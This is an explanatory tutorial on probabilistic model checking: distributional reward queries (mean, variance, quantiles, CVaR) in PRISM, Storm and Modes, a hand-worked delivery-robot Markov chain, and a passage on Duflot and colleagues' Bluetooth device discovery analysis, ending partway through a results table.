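# Mean, variance and quantile queries on the reward of robots and protocols in probabilistic model checking

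## Models, rewards and the questions one can ask

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for analysing systems that behave partly at random, such as a robot whose wheels slip or a network protocol that waits a random time before it resends a message. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system, with a probability for each random step, and states a question about it in a formal language. A program then explores every state the model can reach and computes the answer. PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers.

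Most questions people ask these programs are about probabilities (how likely is the robot to reach its dock within 100 steps?) or averages (how much energy does it use on the way, on average?). An average doesn't show how much a quantity varies from run to run. Suppose a hospital robot can take either of two routes, and both take ten minutes on average. The steady route always takes ten minutes. The risky route takes five minutes on 95% of trips and 105 minutes on the rest, because a lift sometimes jams. Anyone deciding whether the robot may carry blood samples needs to know how much the trip time varies, as well as its average.

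### Chains, decision processes and policies

The simplest model is the discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC). It has a set of states, an initial state and, for each state, fixed probabilities for the next state. It involves no choices. For example, a sender on a radio link that loses one packet in ten can be modelled as a DTMC with two states. It moves from "sending" to "delivered" with probability 0.9 and stays in "sending" with probability 0.1.

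Storm's user guide works through a slightly richer chain, which models Knuth and Yao's protocol for simulating a fair six-sided die with a fair coin. Three flips have eight equally likely outcomes. Six stand for the faces of the die, and the other two return the protocol to its state after the first flip, from which two more flips make a new attempt. The model has only 13 states, so it can be checked by hand and is useful for trying out definitions.

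A Markov decision process (MDP) adds choice. Each state has one or more actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities for the next state. A robot at a junction might have the actions "short crowded corridor" and "long empty corridor", each with its own chance of delay. The designer may not control these choices. In the same guide, Storm analyses a protocol in which four processes elect a leader by passing messages, and the model leaves open which process moves next. A query about such a model must ask for a minimum or a maximum, or Storm returns an error. In this protocol, the minimum probability that the processes elect a leader within 40 steps is 49/128, or about 0.38, which is the probability under the least favourable order of events.

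A policy is a rule that settles every choice in an MDP. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state. Other policies use memory of what has happened, like a robot that takes the crowded corridor only if it is already running late. Once a policy has fixed every choice, only chance remains, and what is left is again a Markov chain, the induced DTMC. (For a policy with memory, its states also record what the policy remembers.)

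A policy that is optimal for one question can be mediocre for another. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, illustrate the use of the induced chain with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The best policy wins with probability 0.6314. They then fixed that policy and used the induced DTMC to compute the probability that the players pick at least all the cherries in time. It was 0.77, compared with 0.91 for a policy designed for cherries alone.

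In the same game, the chance of winning is sensitive to the probabilities assumed for the die. When Volk and colleagues let each face have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6, the best achievable chance of winning ranged from 0.43 to 0.80. The figure 0.6314 is correct to four decimals for the model, but its accuracy for a real game depends on the probabilities used in the model.

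### Rewards

A reward structure assigns a non-negative number to each state of a DTMC, or to each state-action pair of an MDP, and these numbers are added up along a run. The term "reward" is conventional but often misleading, since the quantity is usually something to be minimized. It might be the battery charge that each move of a robot uses, or the number of packets that collide in a radio protocol. In the die model, each coin flip has a reward of 1. A model can have several reward structures, such as one for the seconds a robot takes and another for the joules it uses.

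The definitions here follow Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng (2024), *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*, which requires rewards to be whole numbers. This restriction is minor, because fractional rewards can be written as whole numbers in a smaller unit.

### Tasks in temporal logic

Total reward needs a stopping point. For "reach the dock" the stopping point is obvious, but tasks are often longer than that, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact language for writing them down. Its formulas are true or false of a run, meaning an infinite sequence of states. The basic ingredients are labels, such as *shelf*, *dock* or *wall*, that hold in some states and not in others. PRISM's *Property Specification* explains the operators that combine them, of which these matter most here:

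- X *a* ("next") is true of a run if *a* holds in its second state.
- F *a* ("eventually") is true if *a* holds in some state of the run, the first one included.
- *a* U *b* ("until") is true if *b* holds in some state and *a* holds in all the states before it.
- G *a* ("always") is true if *a* holds in every state.

The task "visit the shelf, then the dock" becomes F (*shelf* ∧ F *dock*), where ∧ means "and". A run that begins start, shelf, corridor, dock satisfies this formula however it continues. A finite beginning with this property is called a good prefix. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix.

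"Never hit a wall", or G ¬*wall* (¬ means "not"), fails this test. A robot that has driven a thousand steps without hitting a wall may still hit one on the next step, so no finite number of steps guarantees that the formula holds. The task therefore has no completion point at which one could measure the accumulated reward.

The restriction still allows some tasks that involve avoidance. A robot that must avoid walls *on its way to the dock* has the task ¬*wall* U *dock*, which is co-safe. F *wall* is also co-safe, and it lets one ask how far the robot travels before its first collision. According to PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, PRISM accepts formulas built with F, U and X but without G. A negation must stand directly before a label, since ¬F *wall* is equivalent to G ¬*wall*.

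Tasks still require careful wording. The formula F (*shelf* ∧ F *dock*) is also true of a robot that passes the dock, goes to the shelf and returns to the dock. If an early visit to the dock should count as a failure, the right formula is ¬*dock* U (*shelf* ∧ F *dock*).

### The reward until the task is complete

All the statistics that follow are statistics of a single random variable, which Elsayed-Aly and colleagues write as X (no relation to the "next" operator). Take a run ω = s₀s₁s₂… of a DTMC, a reward structure r and a co-safe formula ψ, and let k be the number of states in the shortest good prefix of ω. Then

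$$X(\omega) = \begin{cases} r(s_0) + r(s_1) + \dots + r(s_{k-2}) & \text{if } \omega \text{ satisfies } \psi,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sum stops at s_{k−2}, so it leaves out the reward of the final state in the prefix. If the states start, shelf, corridor and dock have rewards 2, 4, 2 and 1, the run described above has k = 4 and X = 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. Leaving out the final reward makes sense when a state's reward represents the time or energy spent there before moving on, since a robot that has just arrived has not yet spent it. In an MDP, the rewards belong to actions, and X adds up the rewards of the k − 1 actions that led to the final state.

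PRISM also leaves out the final state's reward. According to its manual, the expected reward is infinite whenever the formula is satisfied with probability below 1, which matters for robots whose tasks can fail. To track a run's progress on ψ, a model checker combines the original model with an automaton for the formula. In the resulting product model, completing the task means reaching one of a set of states.

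### Five ways to summarise X

In the die model, X is the number of coin flips. It equals 3 with probability 3/4, 5 with probability 3/16, 7 with probability 3/64, and so on. Storm computes the mean as 11/3, and the other values in the table follow from the same probabilities.

| Statistic | Definition | Coin flips per die roll |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, E(X) | sum of x · Pr(X = x) over all values x | 11/3 ≈ 3.67 |
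| Variance, Var(X) | mean of (X − E(X))² | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 |
| Mode | the value x with the largest Pr(X = x) | 3 |
| Quantile, or value-at-risk, at level α | smallest x with Pr(X ≤ x) ≥ α | 5 at α = 0.9 |
| Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α | mean of X over the worst 1 − α share of runs | 20/3 ≈ 6.67 at α = 0.9 |

The variance is in squared units, so people often quote its square root, the standard deviation, which here is 4/3 flips. To guarantee a limit for a given share of runs, one needs the quantile. Five flips are enough for at least 90% of die rolls, but three are not. CVaR concerns the runs that exceed that limit or come closest to exceeding it.

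In formulas, CVaR is an average of quantiles:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_\nu(X)\, d\nu .$$

When rewards are whole numbers, the worst 10% of runs usually includes only some of the runs at its lowest value, and the calculation has to account for this. Die rolls that take seven or more flips make up 6.25% of all rolls and average 23/3 flips. The other 3.75% comes from rolls that take exactly five flips. These make up far more than 3.75% of all rolls, so only some of them count. The average over the worst 10% is (0.0625 · 23/3 + 0.0375 · 5) / 0.1 = 20/3 flips.

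Elsayed-Aly and colleagues also paraphrase CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the value-at-risk. For the die, that would be the average over all rolls with five or more flips, which is 17/3, one flip lower than the correct value given by the integral. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) divides up the boundary value as the integral does, but averages over the *lowest* share of outcomes. This suits quantities one wants more of, but costs call for the highest share, which is what CVaR refers to below unless noted otherwise.

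For the hospital robot's steady route, the variance is 0 and the mean, mode, quantile and CVaR are all 10 minutes. The risky route has the same mean, a standard deviation of about 22 minutes, a mode of 5 and a CVaR at level 0.9 of 55. But its quantile at level 0.9 is only 5 minutes, so comparing the routes by that quantile alone would favour the risky one. The jammed lift affects only 5% of trips, and the 0.9 quantile excludes the slowest 10%. The quantile jumps to 105 minutes just above level 0.95. A quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are, and it can be very sensitive to the chosen level.

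### Writing the question down

PRISM's ordinary notation for an expected reward is `R=? [ F (goal=1 & F goal=2) ]`, which asks for the mean reward until the variable *goal* equals 1 and, at that point or later, equals 2. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues extend this with a place for the statistic. Their distributional query has the form

$$R^{f(r)}_{=?}[\,\psi\,],$$

where r is a reward structure, ψ a co-safe formula and f the statistic: mean, variance, standard deviation, mode, value-at-risk or CVaR. The value of the query is f(X). They give two examples for DTMCs:

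$$R^{\mathrm{Var}(r_{energy})}_{=?}[\,F(goal_1 \wedge F\, goal_2)\,] \qquad\qquad R^{\mathrm{mode}(r_{coll})}_{=?}[\,F\, sent_1 \vee F\, sent_2\,]$$

The left query returns the variance of the energy a robot uses until it has visited one location and then another. The right query returns the most likely number of packet collisions before a protocol sends either of two messages (∨ means "or").

In an MDP, X has no distribution until a policy is in place, so the query has to optimise over policies. Replacing "=?" with "min=?" asks for the smallest value of f(X) that any policy can bring about, or strictly the greatest lower bound on those values. "max=?" works the same way in the other direction. Thus

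$$R^{\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.9}(r_{time})}_{\min=?}[\,F\, goal\,]$$

asks how short a robot can make the average of its slowest 10% of trips to the goal.

Here the choice of statistics narrows to the mean and CVaR. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues prefer CVaR to value-at-risk or to a trade-off between mean and variance, noting that these alternatives are not *coherent* risk measures. Coherence is a short list of consistency conditions, one of which is that the risk of several costs together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks. Quantiles can violate this condition badly. If the hospital robot makes three independent trips on the risky route, each has a 0.9-quantile of 5 minutes, so the separate quantiles add up to 15 minutes. But the chance that the robot meets no jammed lift on any of the three trips is only about 86%, so the 0.9-quantile of the total is 115 minutes.

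After the optimisation, one can still compute the variance, the mode or a quantile on the DTMC induced by the resulting policy, using a different reward structure and formula if necessary. The variance obtained this way is that of the chosen policy. Another policy may have a lower variance, just as another policy in the orchard game picked more cherries.

### What the tools offer

The distributional queries are implemented in a prototype that Elsayed-Aly and colleagues built on top of PRISM and put online with their models, but they are not part of the standard PRISM release. In PRISM's manual, as of December 2026, the R operator always stands for an expected value. PRISM can compute the expected reward until a state is reached or a co-safe formula is satisfied, up to a time limit, over the whole run or at one instant, as well as the long-run average. It has no operator for variance, mode,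 quantile or CVaR.

Storm's source code contains a quantile query, and *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) lists quantiles as a feature for both DTMCs and MDPs. But *Properties*, the documentation page for Storm's query language, lists only expected values and long-run averages as reward queries. Storm's front page, which in May 2026 announced version 1.13.0, also omits quantiles from its list of queries. To use the quantile query, the user writes a condition such as "the probability of reaching the goal with reward at most B is greater than 0.9" and leaves B open, and Storm solves for B. This is essentially the problem posed in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013), which is to find the least reward bound within which the system reaches its target with at least a given probability.

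The code also prints a warning if the condition uses "at least" where it should use "greater than", because the search might then never end. With the die, for example, no finite number of flips is certain to complete a roll, so a search for a B that works with probability at least 1 could go on forever.

Storm offers another way to obtain a distribution, which the tutorial does document. Volk and colleagues query the maximum probability of winning the orchard game within k rounds, for every k from 0 to 40. In a DTMC, a series like this gives Pr(X ≤ k) point by point. If the task is certain to finish, a long enough series lets one calculate all five statistics to any desired accuracy. In an MDP, the series may not give the distribution under any single policy, because the policy that is best for a limit of 20 rounds may differ from the one that is best for 30.

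The Modest Toolset is a released tool with syntax for both quantile and CVaR queries. Budde and colleagues report that its simulator, modes, has accepted them since version 3.1.287. Modes samples runs at random instead of exploring every state, and returns an estimate with a confidence interval. The size of the model therefore hardly matters, but there is a small chance, which the user sets in advance, that the true value lies outside the interval. Its CVaR is the low-end version, which matters to users whose rewards represent costs.

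## A delivery robot worked by hand

In this made-up example, a robot waits at its dock for an order, fetches a parcel from a shelf and drives back. The model's numbers are small enough to check on paper, and its rewards stand for units of battery charge.

| State | Charge used | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| dock | 1 | dock (0.5) or shelf (0.5) |
| shelf | 0 | clear (0.9) or blocked (0.1) |
| clear | 2 | dock |
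| blocked | 12 | dock |

In each step at the dock, an order arrives with probability 0.5. Reaching the shelf adds nothing to the reward, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short. With probability 0.1, a pallet blocks the aisle back and the robot has to take a long detour. The robot makes no choices, so the model is a DTMC.

The task is F (*shelf* ∧ F *dock*). If a run begins dock, dock, shelf, clear, dock, those five states are its shortest good prefix. The last state's reward doesn't count, so the trip's total reward is 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4 units.

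### The automaton

Asking for the charge used until the robot reaches the dock, F *dock*, doesn't measure the trip, because the robot starts at the dock and the formula is true at once. Kwiatkowska and Parker's *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* defines the reward in such a case as an empty sum, which is 0. Choosing a different target state doesn't help, because the trip starts and ends in the same state, which doesn't show whether the robot has been to the shelf.

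A model checker adds the missing memory with a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). This is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one after another and changes its own state by fixed rules, with no randomness. For a co-safe formula, one can build a DFA that accepts exactly the good prefixes, a fact that Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, use to plan for teams of robots. The delivery task needs three automaton states:

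| Automaton state | Meaning | On *shelf* | On *dock* | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | shelf not yet visited | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁ | shelf visited, dock still to come | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂ | task complete | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

No state in this model has both labels. If one did, the automaton would move directly from q₀ to q₂, because F *dock* also holds if the current state is labelled *dock*.

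The automaton never leaves q₂, because a good prefix is enough to satisfy the formula, as *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) notes.

### The product

The product model runs the robot and the automaton side by side. Each of its states is a pair (s, q) of a robot state and an automaton state. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, a set of lecture slides, defines it with two rules, where δ(q, L(s)) is the automaton state that follows q when the automaton reads the labels of s:

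- The product starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, L(s₀))), so the automaton has already read the labels of the initial state.
- The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) is P(s, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Katoen uses the same construction to detect violations of safety properties, but with an automaton that accepts bad prefixes instead of good ones.

The delivery robot starts in (dock, q₀), since reading *dock* leaves the automaton in q₀. From there it either stays or moves to (shelf, q₁). It then enters the aisle, in (clear, q₁) or (blocked, q₁), and both lead to (dock, q₂), where the task is complete. So the program needs only five of the 4 × 3 = 12 possible pairs. Exploring past completion would add three more, the other robot states paired with q₂, but the program can leave these out because no reward counts after completion.

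The dock now appears twice, as (dock, q₀) at the start and (dock, q₂) at the end. Completing the task now means reaching (dock, q₂). As Katoen notes, the automaton doesn't affect the probabilities, because every run of the original chain matches exactly one run of the product.

The same construction works for an MDP, where the automaton state also serves as memory for the policy. Faruq and colleagues point out that a policy depending only on the current product state becomes a policy in the original model with one memory mode for each automaton state. A robot that could choose its moves would need this memory, because at the dock it should set out if it has no parcel and stop if it has delivered one.

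### The mean

Let m(s) be the mean charge the robot will still use, starting from product state s, until the task is complete. At (dock, q₂) it is 0. In any other state the robot uses r(s), moves to a random successor s′, and from there uses m(s′) on average. How it got to s′ makes no difference, because the product state records everything relevant to what follows. Averaging over the successors gives

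$$m(s) = r(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, m(s').$$

In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give these equations for MDPs, with a minimum or maximum over the actions in each state. A DTMC has no actions to compare, so its equations form a linear system with one unknown per state.

For the robot, most of the system solves itself from the end backwards. The two aisle states have means 2 and 12, so the mean at the shelf is 0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 12 = 3. The dock's equation contains its own unknown, because the robot may stay there:

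$$x = 1 + 0.5x + 0.5 \cdot 3,$$

which gives x = 5. The mean trip costs 5 units.

The equations are valid only if the robot is certain to finish. Suppose it could break down for good, in a state that has reward 0 and leads only to itself. The equation for that state would be x = 0 + x, which every number satisfies. The mean from that state is infinite by the usual convention. A model checker finds such states by analysing the graph before it solves any equations.

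### The second moment and the variance

The variance needs the second moment as well, which is the mean of the squared cost. Write B for the charge still to be used from s, and B′ for the part of it that comes after the first step. Then B = r(s) + B′, and squaring gives

$$B^2 = r(s)^2 + 2\,r(s)\,B' + B'^2 .$$

Taking means on both sides, and writing u(s) for the mean of B² from state s, one gets

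$$u(s) = r(s)^2 + 2\,r(s)\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,m(s') + \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,u(s').$$

Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2013), in *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes*, prove this equation for rewards that add up until a terminal state. They credit Sobel (1982) with the original version, which was for discounted rewards.

The aisle states have second moments 2² = 4 and 12² = 144. The shelf has reward 0, so its second moment is just the average of these, 0.9 · 4 + 0.1 · 144 = 18. At the dock,

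$$u = 1^2 + 2 \cdot 1 \cdot (0.5 \cdot 5 + 0.5 \cdot 3) + 0.5u + 0.5 \cdot 18 = 18 + 0.5u,$$

so u = 36. The variance is 36 − 5² = 11, and the standard deviation is about 3.3 units.

Once the means are known, the first two terms of the equation for u(s) are plain numbers. The equation then has the same form as the one for the mean, with a different reward. Tamar and colleagues use this observation to prove that the solution is unique, but it has a practical use too. PRISM's R operator computes only means, yet it can produce a second moment if the user supplies the right rewards. For the robot these are 1 + 2 · 4 = 9 at the dock, 0 at the shelf, 4 in the clear aisle and 144 in the blocked one:

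```
dtmc
module robot
  // 0 = dock, 1 = shelf, 2 = clear, 3 = blocked
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.5:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [] s>=2 -> (s'=0);
endmodule
rewards "charge"
  s=0 : 1;
  s=2 : 2;
  s=3 : 12;
endrewards
rewards "second"
  s=0 : 9;
  s=2 : 4;
  s=3 : 144;
endrewards
```

The query `R{"charge"}=? [ F (s=1 & F s=0) ]` has the value 5, and the same query with "second" in place of "charge" has the value 36. In general the new rewards depend on the automaton state as well as the robot state, so the user would have to add the automaton to the model as an extra variable. That isn't necessary here, because only visits to the dock before the robot reaches the shelf count.

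One can also solve for the variance directly. The Yahtzee Manifesto, a website about the dice game, describes a technique that needs only the means and skips the second moment. Writing v(s) for the variance of the cost from state s, the equation is

$$v(s) = \Big[\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,m(s')^2 - \Big(\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,m(s')\Big)^2\Big] + \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,v(s').$$

The bracket is the uncertainty that a single step adds. It is 9 at the shelf, where the robot finds out whether the aisle is blocked, and 1 at the dock. The dock's equation is then v = 1 + 0.5v + 0.5 · 9, which again gives v = 11. The variance equation is linear in v once the means are known. Tamar and colleagues call it non-linear, which is correct while the means are still unknown, because it contains their squares.

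The direct method also shows where the variance of 11 comes from. The aisle contributes 9 and the wait at the dock contributes 2, so an engineer who wants more predictable trips should start with the pallets.

It is also safer numerically. If a trip had a mean cost of a million units and a standard deviation of 3, the second moment would be 10¹² + 9, and a solver accurate to six digits would lose the 9. Subtracting approximate moments can also produce a negative variance. Tamar and colleagues got negative variances in the last two states of a 30-state chain when they approximated the mean and second moment by polynomials, and they had to add a constraint to prevent this.

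Mean and variance can also rank states very differently. Of the robot's states, the blocked aisle has the highest mean, with 12 units still to accumulate, but its variance is 0 because nothing uncertain remains. Tamar and colleagues found a less obvious case in a simulated maze where a ball has to be steered to a target. The mean time to the target grew roughly in line with distance, but the standard deviation was higher in one area before the first turn than at the point farthest from the target.

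### The distribution

The robot's costs follow a simple pattern. It spends n steps at the dock with probability 0.5ⁿ, and its trip then costs n + 2 units if the aisle is clear or n + 12 if it is blocked. (Most models have no such formula, and a program has to build up the distribution numerically.)

| Cost x | Pr(X = x) | Pr(X ≤ x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4500 | 0.4500 |
| 4 | 0.2250 | 0.6750 |
| 5 | 0.1125 | 0.7875 |
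| 6 | 0.0563 | 0.8438 |
| 7 | 0.0281 | 0.8719 |
| 8 | 0.0141 | 0.8859 |
| 9 | 0.0070 | 0.8930 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.8965 |
| 11 | 0.0018 | 0.8982 |
| 12 | 0.0009 | 0.8991 |
| 13 | 0.0504 | 0.9496 |
| 14 | 0.0252 | 0.9748 |
| 15 | 0.0126 | 0.9874 |
| 16 | 0.0063 | 0.9937 |

The probabilities halve with each unit up to 12. A second hump begins at 13 and consists almost entirely of trips with a blocked aisle.

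The mode and the quantiles must be read from this table because the mean and variance don't determine them. For example, another robot that uses 4 units on eleven trips out of twelve and 16 units on the twelfth also has mean 5 and variance 11. Its mode and 0.9-quantile are both 4, while the delivery robot's are 3 and 13.

The mean and the variance each require solving one linear system, with one unknown per product state, however large the rewards are. To compute the distribution, a program must also track the reward accumulated so far in each state, and there can be far more combinations of state and accumulated reward than states.

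### Sizing a battery

Suppose the robot starts each trip with a full battery, and we have to choose the battery's capacity in units of charge. The table shows what happens if we set the capacity to each statistic. The last column gives the average shortfall in charge on the trips that the battery can't complete.

| Capacity | Statistic | Trips completed | Average shortfall on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
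| 3 | mode | 45.0% | 3.6 |
| 4 | median (0.5-quantile) | 67.5% | 4.5 |
| 5 | mean | 78.8% | 5.3 |
| 9 | 0.89-quantile | 89.3% | 4.8 |
| 13 | 0.9-quantile | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.99-quantile | 99.4% | 2.0 |

More than half of all trips use more electricity than the mode. The mean is also a poor choice. *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* (2025) warns that a wide spread, skewness or several peaks can make the expected value unrepresentative, and this small model has all three. The mean is still useful for planning the electricity supply. A thousand trips use about 5,000 units in total, with a standard deviation of only about 105, because high-use and low-use trips largely cancel out.

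Adding a safety margin of two standard deviations gives 11.6 units. This is enough for just under 90% of the robot's trips, compared with nearly 98% under a normal distribution. The difference arises because 11.6 falls in the gap between the two humps, where extra capacity covers almost no additional trips.

The answer to the sizing question is a quantile. *Advances in Symbolic Probabilistic Model Checking with PRISM* gives almost the same example, the smallest energy budget that ensures a 90% chance of completing a list of jobs. The delivery robot needs 13 units for a 90% chance, but only 9 for an 89% chance.

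The quantile jumps because the aisle is sometimes blocked. Trips with a clear aisle make up exactly 90% of the total, and a few of them accumulate many units because the robot waited a long time at the dock. The share of trips that accumulate at most x units therefore rises slowly towards 0.9 and is still 0.8991 at 12 units. It passes 0.9 at 13 units, the lowest total for a trip with a blocked aisle. The quantile takes the values 10, 11 and 12 only for levels between about 0.893 and 0.899.

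An equally small error in the model can have the same effect. If the aisle is blocked on 9% of trips instead of 10%, the mean falls from 5 to 4.9, but the 0.9-quantile drops from 13 to 9. Budde and colleagues describe this as a basic property of quantiles, which do not vary continuously with the distribution. Nobody is likely to know the blocking rate to within one percentage point, so a buyer should also check the quantiles at neighbouring levels before trusting either number.

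CVaR at level 0.9 counts only some of the trips at the boundary value, as it did for the die rolls. Trips that cost 14 units or more make up 5.04% of the total, and they cost 15 units on average. To fill the worst 10%, another 4.96% must come from trips that cost exactly 13. The result is

$$\frac{0.0504 \cdot 15 + 0.0496 \cdot 13}{0.1} \approx 14.01.$$

This is almost the same as the average charge used on a trip with a blocked aisle, which is 14, because almost all of the worst tenth of trips have a blocked aisle. The buyer can use CVaR to judge how bad the worst trips are, and so how much charge a rescue or a spare battery might have to provide, but not as the battery capacity to buy. CVaR is also much less sensitive than the quantile to the chance of a blocked aisle, falling only to 13.64 when that chance is 9%.

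The simulator modes would instead report the mean of the 90% of trips with the lowest totals, which is 4.00 units. The overall mean of 5 is 0.9 times that figure plus 0.1 times the mean of the worst 10%, so the mean of the worst 10% is (5 − 0.9 · 4.00) / 0.1, or about 14 units.

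## Expected time and energy in Bluetooth device discovery

The delivery robot's model has four states and a fixed starting state, whereas a real protocol can have billions of states and no known starting point. In *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery*, Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006) used PRISM to compute how long two Bluetooth devices take to find each other, starting from any of 17 billion configurations. They analysed versions 1.1 and 1.2 of the Bluetooth standard, which later versions have replaced, so the figures don't describe current devices. They are still a good example of how expected rewards can help a protocol designer.

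### How two devices find each other

Bluetooth is a short-range radio standard. To cope with interference, connected devices hop together between 79 frequencies in an order set by one of them. Devices that have never been in contact don't share an order, so they must first go through a discovery phase. This phase uses considerably more power than the rest of the protocol, and existing connections stop working while it lasts.

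During discovery, one device (the sender) broadcasts short messages and the other (the receiver) listens for them. Both use the same 32 frequencies, and their clocks tick every 312.5 microseconds.

The sender hops quickly. It sends on two frequencies in two slots, listens for replies on the same two frequencies in the next two slots, and moves on to another pair. In 32 slots, or 10 milliseconds, it covers 16 frequencies, called a "train", and then repeats them. With the 32 frequencies arranged in a circle, each train consists of 16 neighbours, such as 3 to 18. The train changes every 1.28 seconds, alternately moving one place around the circle and jumping to the other side.

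The receiver moves to the next frequency only every 1.28 seconds and sleeps most of the time to save power. In the model, it wakes every 0.64 seconds and listens for 11.25 milliseconds, which is long enough for the sender to go through a whole train of frequencies. If the receiver's frequency isn't in the train, it receives nothing and goes back to sleep. Each failed attempt adds 0.64 seconds, far more than any other step, so the total time depends mainly on how many times the receiver goes back to sleep.

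When the receiver hears a message, it replies two slots later and moves to the next frequency. It then picks a random whole number N from 0 to 127 and waits 2N slots before listening again. Without this random wait, or back-off, the replies of two receivers that answer the same message could keep colliding.

### From the standard to a Markov chain

Duflot and colleagues modelled one sender and one receiver. Both follow fixed rules, and only the back-off N is random, taking each of its values with probability 1/128, so the model is a DTMC. Each slot has a reward of 1, and a run is complete when the sender has received a chosen number of replies. The model leaves out radio noise and clock drift, and replies cannot collide because there is only one receiver. The results therefore apply to two devices with nothing else nearby.

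Even this small scenario produces a huge model, because some events last thousands of slots while others take only one. A common remedy is to divide all durations by the same factor, but that would erase the single-slot events. The team instead used three simplifications specific to this protocol:

- While the receiver sleeps, nothing random happens. A single step with a reward of 2,012 can therefore replace the 2,012 slots of sleep.
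- When the receiver starts to listen, the current state already determines whether it will hear anything. If it won't, the model adds the 36 slots of listening to the same step, for a total of 2,048.
- The receiver replies exactly when the sender is listening on the same frequency. Every reply therefore arrives, and the model doesn't need to check.

These changes do not alter the total time of any run. In one experiment, they cut the number of states from 941 billion to 3.4 billion and model-checking time from more than 15 hours to 2 seconds.

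The team assumed that the sender is already broadcasting when the receiver first listens, but that the sender could be anywhere in its sequence and the receiver's clock could have any value. This gives 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) possible initial states. The equations for the mean have one unknown per state, as they did for the delivery robot, so solving them gives the mean for every initial state at once. To fit the problem on a workstation with 1 GB of memory, the team split it into 32 models, one for each frequency on which the receiver might start.

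According to PRISM's *Bluetooth Device Discovery*, these models average 3.4 billion states each if the sender waits for one reply and 56 billion if it waits for two. PRISM stores each model as a decision diagram, a graph in which repeated parts appear only once, instead of listing every state. The average one-reply model takes up only 268 kilobytes. For three to five replies, the team obtained some results but couldn't cover every initial state.

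### The worst case and the average

In the notation that PRISM now uses, the query for the worst case is

```
filter(max, R{"time"}=? [ F rec=mrec ], "init")
```

where `rec` counts the replies so far and `mrec` is the number required. The inner query gives the expected time from each state, and the filter picks the largest value among the initial states. If I is the set of initial states and E_s(X) is the expected time from state s, the worst case and the average are

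$$\max_{s \in I} E_s(X) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{s \in I} p(s)\,E_s(X).$$

The average requires a probability p(s) for each initial state, and the worst case doesn't. These are the results for version 1.2:

| | One reply | Two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest expected time | 2 slots (0.000625 s) | 146 slots (0.0456 s) |
| Longest expected time | 8,229 slots (2.5716 s) | 16,565 slots (5.177 s) |
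| Initial states with the longest time | 860,160 | 518 |

The one-reply times are exact, because nothing random happens before the first reply. The two-reply times are means over the back-off, which accounts for 127 of the 146 slots in the best case. A single run can take slightly longer than 5.177 seconds if the back-off is long, but the receiver never sleeps more than eight times before its second reply, so no run takes much more than 5.2 seconds.

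PRISM also reports which initial states give the longest time, and Duflot and colleagues used this to trace how the delay arises. In their example for one reply, the receiver starts on frequency 1 just after the sender has used that frequency for the last time before a change of train. The next train covers frequencies 3 to 18, and the one after it covers 4 to 19. The receiver moves up to frequency 2 and then to 3 over the same period, but is just outside the train each time. The receiver sleeps four times before the sender jumps to the other side of the circle and reaches the receiver's frequency.

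If all initial states are equally likely, the average time is much lower, at about 0.8 seconds for one reply and 0.95 for two. These averages follow from the sleep probabilities in the table below. Equal likelihood is a natural assumption for two devices with unrelated clocks, but devices that switch on together, for example, might start in certain alignments more often. The worst-case time does not depend on how likely each initial state is.

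The weakness of the worst case is that it may almost never happen. Only about three in 100 million initial states lead to the longest expected time for two replies, so a simulation that picked initial states at random would need some 33 million runs, on average, to find one. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker point out in *Probabilistic model checking in practice* that a simulator would have to treat each initial state separately to match an exhaustive analysis. But for a single reply, random simulation would do nearly as well as exhaustive analysis. The receiver sleeps four times from 12% of the initial states, all of which lead to times within about 11 milliseconds of the maximum, and a few dozen random runs would almost certainly include one of these states.

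### A plausible assumption that gives the wrong answer

One can estimate the distribution of the time to two replies by adding two independent copies of the time to the first reply, plus the back-off. This assumes that the wait for the second reply is independent of the first and has the same distribution. Duflot and colleagues calculated this estimate and compared it with the exact result. The table, with data from PRISM's page on the study, gives the probability that the receiver sleeps at most K times when all initial states are equally likely.

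| K | One reply (v1.2) | One reply (v1.1) | Two replies (v1.2), exact | Two replies (v1.2), assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.1% | 45.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 63.4% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 38.4% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 73.2% | 73.0% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 68.1% |
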